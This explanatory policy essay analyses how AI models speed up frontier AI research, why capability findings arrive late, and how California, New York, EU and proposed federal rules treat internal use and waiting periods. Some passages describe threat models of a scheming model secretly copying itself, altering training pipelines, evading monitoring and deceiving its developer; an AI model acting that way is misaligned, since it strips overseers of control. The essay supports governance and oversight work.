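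Task-level numbers don't belong in the formula. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic regularly tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. Setting $s$ to 52 would imply almost six extra years of progress in six weeks, which didn't happen. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but code is only one input to research, and more of it isn't always better.

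The formula also needs a correction. Mythos Preview didn't arrive at a company without AI. It replaced Claude Opus 4.6, which staff were already using, so its own contribution was only the difference:

$$(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}})L$$

If research ran at 2.0 times the unassisted pace with the new model and would have run at 1.6 times with the old one, the new model added (2.0 − 1.6) × 42 = 16.8 days. These numbers are also illustrative. The uncorrected formula gives 42 days, 2.5 times as much.

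Whether 16.8 or 42 days is the right figure depends on what an earlier finding would have changed. If staff would have kept using the old model while they waited, the delay made a difference of 16.8 days. If the developer would have stopped using AI for research entirely, it made a difference of 42 days. The first is far more likely, so the uncorrected formula overstates the effect of any single late finding.

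But a company can be moving much faster than it would without AI even when each model improves only slightly on the last. Suppose five models arrive one after another, each in use for 42 days, and raise the speed-up factor from 1.0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2. Each model produces only 8.4 more days of progress than its predecessor would have in the same 42 days. Over the full 210 days, though, the company makes 126 more days of progress than it would have made without AI. A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor might report a modest change each time. Anthropic's threshold avoids this problem because it compares progress with the rate expected without significant AI contributions.

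Redwood Research objected to a related argument in the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic had said that even if AI caused the recent rise in its capability trend, earlier models would be responsible, not Mythos Preview. Redwood Research thought this was backwards, though a fairly minor issue, because if weaker models already speed up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

Slow adoption and weaker snapshots reduce the numbers further. If the factor climbs steadily from 1.6 to 2.0 over the six weeks, as staff learn to use the model and better snapshots arrive, it averages 0.2 above 1.6 and the new model adds 8.4 days. That is half of what the model would add if the factor were 2.0 from the start. Restricting access reduces the effect much more. If 5% of researchers used the model and its benefit grew in proportion to the number of users, it would add less than one day in six weeks.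 It would add more if those researchers worked on the most important projects. A developer can therefore get some evidence from real use with very little acceleration, although a small pilot will miss rare failures.

### When the model helps build its successor

So far the speed-up factor has stayed fixed or levelled off. The loop that worried Stix and colleagues would make the factor keep rising, because the new model would help produce a better one before the report comes out.

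Suppose a successor model needs 80 days of work at the unassisted pace. The company would finish it in 50 days with the old model, which speeds up the work by a factor of 1.6, or in 40 days with the new model, which speeds it up by a factor of 2.0. If the report comes out on day 42, using the new model means the successor is ready two days before the report instead of eight days after it.

This barely changes the progress made before the report. Even if the successor immediately raised the factor to 2.5, two days of using it would add only one extra day of progress. The timing matters because the report now describes a model that is no longer the company's best, and because the next round of research starts ten days early.

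Improvements may also come as a stream of snapshots, so that the factor rises a little every day. If it grows by $g$ a day during the lag, the total becomes

$$(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}})L+\tfrac{1}{2}gL^2$$

If the factor rises from 2.0 to 2.5 over 42 days, compounding adds 10.5 days to the original 16.8, for a total of 27.3. If the lag doubles to 84 days and the factor keeps rising at the same rate, to 3.0, the first term doubles to 33.6 days but the compounding term quadruples to 42, for a total of 75.6. This is slightly generous to the critics, because the old model would have produced some improvements too. A lag of a few weeks therefore leaves fairly little room for compounding, while a report that comes out every three to six months leaves much more.

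Limited computing power may slow the loop, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments and training runs. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

There is little sign that compounding was large during the six-week Mythos Preview lag, since Mythos 5 was no further above the old trend than Mythos Preview. A lag of the same length could allow more progress by the autumn, when METR estimated Anthropic's pace at about twice the old one.

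### What a developer can and can't take back

METR's 2025 essay doesn't directly support the third step. In a footnote, METR argued that the risks of training a model persist after training stops, because someone could still steal the model, whereas the risks of internal use end when that use ends. The point about internal use holds for an employee who misuses a model, but not for research, because the company keeps whatever its staff learned by using the model.

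How much a developer could undo depends on the kind of result:

- Methods are the hardest. A company can decide not to use a better training technique, but its researchers will still know about it, and some of them will eventually work elsewhere.
- Code is reversible in principle. In practice other people build on it within days, and Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase by May, according to Tom's Hardware.
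- A successor in training is easier to stop than the critics' argument suggests. The developer can halt the run, keep the model away from staff or delete it. Anthropic notes that its risk assessments also inform decisions about whether and how to continue ongoing training.

Pace is different, because a developer can offset faster progress by pausing later. In the illustrative case, the company has made 84 days' worth of progress by day 42, a point it would have reached on day 52.5 with the old model. A pause of ten and a half days would put it back on its old schedule. So if the harm is that the world has less time to prepare, the third step fails, provided the developer is willing to pause. Competition makes that unlikely, and Anthropic's policy doesn't require a company to offset progress it made before a finding.

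The third step is strongest when the model itself is untrustworthy. Stix and colleagues warn that a scheming model could alter its developer's training pipelines, make hidden copies of itself and gradually gain a foothold in the company's systems. A pause wouldn't undo any of this unless somebody found the damage. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic addresses reversible and irreversible threats from internal use separately and claims it is likely to mitigate both.

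That distinction is a reason to run different checks at different times. If the irreversible damage comes from misalignment, the alignment check has to come first, and waiting for an accurate finding about acceleration is less risky. Anthropic followed this order with Mythos Preview, though one day was very little time for the alignment check.

The AI Futures Project accepts in a footnote that internal use might help a company assess whether its model is aligned, but would prefer the company to learn this in settings with lower stakes than AI research. That seems right, because a model could reveal a habit of evading restrictions while writing ordinary business software, where it would have much less opportunity to influence the next model.

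### Too late for what?

A finding is late only if having it earlier would have changed something. When a developer reports that its model did not cross the threshold, the model may have been below it throughout the lag, in which case no precaution was delayed. This is probably what happened in April, since most estimates of Mythos Preview's speed-up factor are below two. For that model, the reply refutes the critics' conclusion.

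The negative finding in April doesn't defeat the general argument, because nobody could be sure of it in February. If the model had crossed the threshold, the research would have gone ahead in the same way. By July, in METR's view, Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

Another reply is that the threshold is an early warning, so a company can cross it some time before the danger arrives. Suppose there are $M$ days of normal progress between the crossing and the danger. A finding is in time if $sL$ is smaller than $M$. At a speed-up factor of $s = 2$, a lag of $L = 42$ days uses up 84 days of that margin. The 113 days between the August report's coverage date and METR's review would use up 226. A developer can choose a threshold with a large margin, but nobody knows how large $M$ is, and a rising speed-up factor shortens the margin in calendar time.

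A late report can also inform decisions about the next model. Anthropic published its finding on Mythos Preview 63 days before it released Mythos 5, which left time to act on any warning before outsiders could use the new model. For internal research, the finding has to come earlier, before staff start using the successor. In the example above, the successor was ready on day 40 and the report came out on day 42, two days too late. METR's November review also came too late, because staff already had Model 4. A report can inform decisions about the next model whenever the lag is shorter than the interval between models, but faster research shortens that interval.

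The fourth step has a bigger gap because it leaves the precautions unspecified. The finding was late, but the delay wasn't what allowed the research to continue, since Anthropic's policy sets no automatic limit on research after a model crosses the threshold. The same six weeks of work could have followed even if the company had declared on 24 February that Mythos Preview had crossed it.

Timing matters more where a finding has consequences. OpenAI, for example, has committed to halt development at its Critical level. If such a finding came six weeks late, the company could do six weeks of research that its own framework would have stopped. A late finding would also defeat much of the purpose of Google DeepMind's safety case.

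Outsiders might also act on a finding even if it changes nothing inside the company. METR argued in 2025 that the public has a right to know about powerful models so that it can prepare or object. Governments, rival developers and safety researchers could have used six weeks' notice of what Mythos Preview could do, but they would have received it only if Anthropic had chosen to tell them or the law had required it.

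## What the law requires about internal use

None of the main frontier AI laws in California, New York or the European Union clearly requires a developer to tell the public about a model that only its staff use. California makes large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. New York will do the same from January 2027. It is still unsettled whether the EU's law covers internal use.

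### California: a public report at release, confidential summaries before it

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so internal use alone doesn't trigger the requirement.

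Under SB 53, a single outside company counts as a third party unless it has access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model. This could matter for a case like Claude Mythos Preview, which several companies had for some weeks before Anthropic published the system card. The law required a report that early only if those companies were mainly using the model for their own work rather than testing it.

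When a large developer assesses whether its own internal use of a frontier model could lead to a catastrophe, it must summarise "any" such assessment for California's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. The developer must send the office this schedule in writing but doesn't need approval for it. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them.

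An earlier version of SB 53 would have made risk assessments of internal models public, but legislators made them confidential late in the process. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists this among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

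The duty to summarise "any" assessments covers only those a developer has made. SB 53 doesn't specify when a developer must assess a new internal model or which tests it must run. The developer decides that in its own published framework. The framework has to explain how the developer manages the risks of internal use, including models that get around oversight. It also has to explain how the developer reviews risks before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally", though SB 53 does not define "extensively".

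The developer must then follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This duty would require a company to assess every model before staff used it only if its framework promised that. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

For AI research capability, the definition of catastrophic risk is probably a bigger problem than the timing. The definition covers foreseeable and material risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A model that doubles the pace of research has done none of these. Its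 developer could reason that faster research makes a loss of control more likely and include the finding in its summary. But if the developer thought the model was well behaved, it could arguably leave the finding out.

Incident reports are due sooner. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Faster research by itself does not count as an incident. Most kinds of incident involve actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This could happen during internal use, months before release, and the same deadlines would apply.

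### New York: similar duties from January 2027

New York's governor signed the final version of the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act's definitions are nearly the same as SB 53's, so it has the same difficulty with research acceleration. Like SB 53, it separates the public report at release from confidential summaries about internal use. In New York, those summaries go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

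The New York office will have somewhat more power. Developers need its agreement to report less often than every three months. The office can share internal-use summaries with other government bodies, whereas California's law provides for sharing incident and whistleblower reports but doesn't mention these summaries. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. The office can also write rules, which might eventually clarify what counts as extensive internal use.

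A large developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. This duty applies well before release, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not its models. An official could therefore learn that a company is developing frontier AI without learning that its staff have a new model.

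The law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If a developer trained a model elsewhere and gave it only to staff in San Francisco, the law might not apply to it until release.

### The EU: does internal use count?

The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A system is one or more models together with the software and tools that let them do things. The Act applies to a general-purpose model when its provider places it on the EU market, and to a system when its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Companies can sign a Code of Practice that sets out how to meet these duties.

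The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, bases the main argument for covering internal models on this phrase. To do research, a model needs access to code, computing power and ways to run experiments. Once a developer connects it to these, the model is part of a system. When staff in the EU start using that system, the developer has put it into service for its own use. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says a model in such a system should then count as placed on the market. On this reading, the developer's duties for the model start with internal use.

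The argument is plausible, but recital 97 also provides one of the best objections to it. It says the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exception only in a footnote. The exception makes whether the duties apply depend on how essential a model's research is to the company's products. A model that writes most of the code for the next commercial model looks essential, while one that a few engineers are trying out doesn't. If so, a model could come within the Act gradually as the company grows to depend on it, and a regulator couldn't identify the date when it did.

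Another objection is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Pistillo again cites recital 97 in reply, arguing that a model working inside an internal system has legally already reached the market.

Pistillo also considers a simpler argument, that using a model inside a business itself counts as placing it on the market. The European Commission's guidelines give this some support, since their examples of placing a model on the market include one "used for internal processes". But this reading would leave little difference between placing a model on the market and putting it into service, and Pistillo finds the argument less persuasive.

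Even if internal use counts, the Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". An AI company might say that this describes a model that does AI research, but Pistillo thinks the exemption is much narrower. A model that also handles security work, or that the company plans to sell, has more than one purpose, and the preamble treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research.

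To separate scientific research from product research, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which gives special treatment to scientific experiments done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Scaling up a production process counts as product research. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be scientific research, but using a model to make better use of the company's AI chips would not. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Scientific research can be large, as with the Large Hadron Collider, and the definition in EU data protection law is broad enough to include applied and privately funded work.

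A further exemption covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads it as covering the work of building a model, but not the later use of that model to develop its successor.

If all the staff using a model are in California, the developer may not have put anything into service in the EU. But the Act also covers some systems outside the EU if people use their output inside it, so sending the model's research results to colleagues in a European office might be enough for the Act to apply.

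For models that the Act covers, the Code of Practice deals with AI research more directly than either state law. It names the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must assess such risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and may continue developing or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also give the regulator a Model Report that describes how they have used the model, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The regulator should therefore learn that a model was used to help build its successors, though possibly only after the model is on sale.

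*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* concludes that regulators would mainly see the company's general safety framework for a purely internal model, because the Model Report is tied to placing a model on the market. Yet the paper also accepts the argument from recital 97 that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, in which case the Model Report should be due then too. The Commission or a court may have to settle this. Until then, a developer can defensibly read the law as allowing it to wait until release to submit the report.

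### One model under each law

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU Code, and its staff in New York and the EU start using a new model on 1 April 2027, the first day of a reporting quarter. The company completes a risk assessment of the internal use in June and releases the model on 31 August. There are no reportable incidents.

| By the end of | California | New York | EU, if internal use doesn't count | EU, if it does |
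|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month one (April) | No summary due yet | No summary due yet; the state knows who the developer is | No Model Report due | Regulator has a Model Report |
| Month three (June) | State has a confidential summary | State has a confidential summary | No Model Report due | Regulator has a Model Report |
| Month five (August) | Public report at release | Public report at release | Regulator has a Model Report | Regulator has a Model Report, with any updates |

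For almost five months, the public would have received nothing about this model under any of these laws beyond the company's general framework. The EU's Model Reports go to the regulator, so the public would mostly depend on the two state laws for a summary of the risks. If the model had doubled the pace of research, the company would have made about ten months' worth of normal progress by release, including six months' worth before either state received a summary.

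The example is favourable to the state laws because the company finished its assessment in time. If it had finished in July, it would have had nothing to summarise in June, and the next summary would not be due until 30 September, a month after release. A Californian developer on a six-month schedule could have the same gap.

Many real models spend less time in internal use. Pistillo cites a May 2026 METR estimate that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. Because summaries are due quarterly, a company can start using a model and release it two months later without a summary falling due in between. For a period of 42 days, as with Mythos Preview, a summary would fall due a little under half the time.

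California can fine a company for failing to send a summary or for breaking its own framework, but SB 53 doesn't give the state the power to order staff to stop using a model.

### What regulators can't see

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies three gaps in these laws: their scope is unclear, assessments can't keep up with changing models, and regulators depend on companies for information.

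The paper suggests reducing the uncertainty about scope by looking at what a system does rather than what the company calls it. A duty could begin when the company relies on the system's work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with weaker safeguards. But regulators would find these conditions hard to check from outside. They could more easily verify a threshold based on the total computing power the company has used to run a model, though this would track the risk less closely.

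Internal models keep changing after an assessment, and many small changes can add up to a much more capable model even if none is large enough to require a new assessment. The EU Code requires updates when capabilities change materially, for instance because of new tools, but the company decides what is material, as it does under the voluntary frameworks.

The hardest gap to close is the lack of information, because a regulator can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists. The paper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but its ban on deploying a model without complying covers only models that leave the company. A developer could use a powerful model internally for years without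 complying and without anyone finding out.

The state summaries are an improvement because companies have to send them without being asked. However, they contain the company's account of its assessments, not the underlying test data, and neither state has an independent way to check that account. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. This shows that independent checking is possible, but the companies gave that access voluntarily.

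### What companies could report, and why they might object

Charnock and colleagues observe that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what companies should disclose about their internal models, and they propose a list of questions. Several would help an outsider judge acceleration: how internal models score on tests of AI research, how long the models work without human direction, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to those doing sensitive work such as AI research.

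The list also has four priorities for companies that won't answer everything:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards are in place
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

These are sensible priorities for catching a misbehaving model, but none covers how much the models speed up research. The paper also discusses asking how long each internal model has been in use, but rates this as less important. It matters a great deal for judging whether findings come too late, because the finding lag starts on the first day of use. That date is easy to report, though publishing it immediately could reveal to competitors when a training run had finished.

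Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of internal models changes significantly. Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, instead want developers to write a report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would argue that the model is safe to deploy. The same report would serve California, New York and the EU, and could usually focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model. In the example above, regulators could have had this report around 1 April, three months before the first state summary.

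Companies have reasonable objections to telling outsiders more. If a company revealed that it was moving computing power to internal research, its rivals might move theirs too. A description of its monitoring could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade it. Internal models are also attractive to thieves because they may be more capable than any model on the market.

Charnock and colleagues propose publishing general summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators over secure channels. This seems right for most of the information, so secrecy is a better argument against telling the public early than against telling a regulator early. But a government office that holds details of every company's best models becomes a target itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already protect confidential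 information, but acknowledges that it takes work to set up secure facilities and recruit expert staff.

The burden on companies is less certain. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, because later reports could reuse existing test results, but they did not estimate the staff time or money involved. They also warn that frequent changes could lead companies to rush their reports. Rules that apply too early could also burden ordinary experiments.

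Requiring companies to disclose what they find may also lead them to investigate less thoroughly. SB 53 makes this worse, because a developer that carries out fewer assessments has less to summarise. Legislators could fix this by specifying which assessments companies must carry out and when.

### Bills before Congress

Three federal proposals were pending in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public text. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced it with colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee.

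The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* describes the FRONTIER Act's regular reports as transparency reports on new model releases. The July version would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The government could therefore stop a model during training, but it would first have to learn about the danger, and a report that arrives with the release would come too late for that.

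Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on several of the same subjects, but none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, Transformer reports. Unless the requirement also covered internal use, a slow approval process would delay release without slowing the company's own research.

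Of the three, the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, depends least on whether a model has been released. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably see models during training and internal use. It also comes closest to governing acceleration, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, and a company working at twice the normal pace would make three years' worth of progress in that time.

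## Proposals to move the trigger earlier

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Congress for rules that would apply as soon as a company starts training a new model or using it internally. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the five principles Amodei wants in a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Two days later, Patel proposed an amendment that would make the speed limit much stricter.

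Under these proposals for dealing with a late finding, a company might have to assess a model when internal use starts, wait a fixed time before using it for AI research, or release it to the public before using it to build a successor.

### Assessing a model when internal use starts

Amodei proposes that companies complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model, and again each time they start using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would also test the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its training or internal use as well as its release. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supports all of this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but expects disputes over what to block because the science of risk assessment is still so weak.

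For Claude Mythos Preview, the rule would have required an assessment around 24 February, when staff got the model, but it might not have produced a finding on AI research capability any sooner. Amodei names alignment, monitoring and security as risks to include, and Anthropic's 24-hour review already covered much of that. A company could plausibly satisfy the rule with a similar review and assess acceleration later. A law could prevent this by requiring a provisional finding on research capability for the snapshot that staff are about to get.

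A thorough assessment also takes weeks. The EU's Code of Practice calls for at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and testing methods, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its August 2025 release and spent three of those weeks testing it. If a company had to finish an assessment like that before anyone used the model, the rule would impose a four-week wait. If it only had to start one, staff could use the model for a month of research before the results came in. Amodei's phrase "each time they commence" could mean either.

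At the start of training there is no model to test, so that assessment can only be a forecast. METR called for better forecasts of this kind in its 2025 essay. They would help a company decide, before it has a model worth stealing, how much security it needs. But forecasts are likely to be least accurate when progress suddenly speeds up. Mythos Preview scored well above the older trend in Anthropic's models, so anyone who had extended that trend would have underestimated it.

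### Assessing the company at regular intervals

Embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, offer a way to avoid choosing a particular point at which to evaluate each model. Amodei wants every frontier company to admit them to judge whether its safety practices are adequate and verify that those practices work as described. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally in September and has since started working with such evaluators. The White House has advocated similar steps across the industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence.

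The same access could support a regular assessment of acceleration. The nearest existing example is METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which examined how fast the company was improving its models as a whole. Evaluators could be required to report on the first of every month which models staff were using, how much research those models did and how quickly capabilities were rising. With a fixed schedule, nobody would have to decide whether a particular snapshot was new, and many small improvements would affect the next report as much as one large one.

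This design places no restrictions on companies between reports, so a law would have to attach a consequence to a bad report. It may also be too slow. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and the benchmark trend they studied takes months to show a change. A monthly report would have to rely on faster, cruder measures, such as staff surveys or the share of research computing that agents use.

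Evaluators also need to be able to report what they find. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Giving a regulator the full version could solve much of that problem without helping rivals. Protecting evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access would be harder. A legal right of access would probably help more than an agreement the company can decline to renew.

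### Waiting periods

Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to improve future ones. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first and would let a qualified agency lengthen this substantially. The wait would start after training and apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote him comparing the wait to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", as control rods slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

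A waiting period bars the newest models from all AI development work and lets older models do any of it, so regulators don't have to decide which kinds of AI assistance are dangerous. That decision would be difficult because, as Amodei points out, recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. AI companies have for years used models to make chips run calculations more efficiently and to write code that filters data. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor without any human intervention or understanding.

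Anthropic is trying a shorter delay. For the first 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. Amodei calls it an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay could get longer.

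The pledge is narrow. Staff can still use a new model straight away for safety research, security or ordinary business, and can use older models for anything. The pledge also exempts models that don't advance the frontier, and it's unclear whether that means Anthropic's own frontier or the industry's. If it means the industry's, a model better than anything Anthropic's researchers had, but slightly behind OpenAI's best, would be exempt.

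A more serious ambiguity is when the 14 days begin. Staff used early versions of Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still training it. If the 14 days begin only when training ends, and nothing restricts early versions, researchers could use a model for six weeks during training, stop for two, and then resume. Anthropic may well intend to keep early versions out of capabilities research too, but the pledge's wording leaves this unclear.

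The length matters as well. Heron, the hypothetical model that staff get on 2 March, has a finding on 20 April that its developer publishes on 12 May. If the wait starts on 2 March and doesn't change those dates:

| Waiting period | Research use can start | Compared with the finding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 March | 49 days before |
| 14 days | 16 March | 35 days before |
| 60 days | 1 May | 11 days after |
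| 90 days | 31 May | 41 days after |

With a 14-day wait, Heron still does research for most of the finding lag. Two weeks contain ten business days, half the minimum in the EU Code. A 60-day wait ends after the developer has its finding but before publication. Only the 90-day wait ends after publication.

The table makes long waits look slightly better than they are, because developers rely partly on research use to reach their findings, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. During a waiting period, staff could observe a new model in other kinds of work and testers could give it research problems, but they couldn't watch it do six weeks of real AI research. The finding would come earlier relative to research use but would probably be less certain.

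A fixed wait also ends on schedule whatever the tests show. If evaluators are still unsure on day 60, or have found something alarming, the wait alone doesn't keep the model out of research on day 61. annawang notes that a wait could instead last until the developer meets some condition. Requiring both seems sensible, so that the model is used in research only once the fixed period has ended and the developer has a finding. The minimum time would discourage rushed tests, and the condition would stop a developer from letting the period pass without reaching a finding.

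### How much time a wait buys

Waiting periods could also slow AI progress. Lifland reports what the AI Futures Project's model predicts:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, the group assumed the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. For the shorter wait, it assumed Anthropic's trial continues throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock ran the group's latest model with a later milestone, superintelligence, and got delays of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait.

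A single wait delays research only a little because researchers keep working with the previous model. In the earlier example, the new model would give a speed-up factor of 2.0 and the old one gives 1.6. A 14-day wait then loses (2.0 − 1.6) × 14 = 5.6 days' worth of normal progress, which takes less than three days to make up at the faster pace. A 60-day wait loses 24 days' worth, which takes 12 days to make up.

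Repeated waits add up, and a simple calculation shows how. Let $W$ be the wait in days and $s$ the speed-up factor that the newest model would provide. In $W$ days the company makes about $sW$ days' worth of normal progress, so its research model is always about that far behind its newest one. If each day's worth of normal progress raises the factor by $s'$, using the older model lowers the factor by about $s'sW$, which is a fraction $s'W$ of the whole. Every step of progress therefore takes longer by about that fraction. Adding up the extra time while the factor rises from $s_0$ to $s_1$ gives a total delay of roughly

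$$W\ln\frac{s_1}{s_0}$$

If the speed-up factor triples, a 14-day wait delays progress by about 15 days and a 60-day wait by about 66. If it rises tenfold, the delays are about 32 and 138 days. The approximation overstates the effect of long waits. The company was working more slowly at the start of each wait than at the end, so its research model isn't quite as far behind as $sW$ implies. This would help explain why Gould and Bostock's 60-day wait delays progress by 2.1 days per day of waiting, compared with 2.6 for their 14-day wait.

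Under this formula, the delay depends on how much the speed-up factor grows and hardly at all on when it grows. This is useful because forecasts of the dates vary widely. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures model in which AI is slower to learn which measured improvements have real value. This ability grows by half a standard deviation, instead of three standard deviations, for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The change moves the forecast date for automating nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is far larger than the delay from any of these waiting periods, but a 60-day wait could still cause a similar delay under either forecast.

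ronbodkin gives the AI Futures Project's median forecast for that milestone as July 2027. Most measures in the strictest federal proposal would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the forecast is right, a waiting period on the same schedule would start too late to delay the milestone.

Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals wouldn't provide that much time. annawang notes that the AI Futures Project has suggested allowing AI research only with models at least nine months old, which seems closer to the scale needed.

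Häggström is much harsher about the trial. If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and no progress happens during the waits, waiting 14 days each time delays that point by 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei wants a law because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. Rivals are also using AI to improve AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that Google DeepMind, the day before the essay came out, credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

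Both sides have a point, but competition explains the gap between 14 and 90 days better than it explains the choice of 14. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Because research continues in the meantime, Lifland's model estimates that it will set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. By that measure, the 14-day wait would slow progress more than the pretraining delay if Anthropic kept it up, although it would delay any one model by less. Lifland also values the trial as practice. Anthropic will have to decide which models count and which work to forbid, and a future regulator could learn from what goes wrong.

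### Release before research use

Patel likes the waiting period but would start it at public release. Under this industry-wide rule, no company could use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time before release to train a model to be honest and to build safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks.

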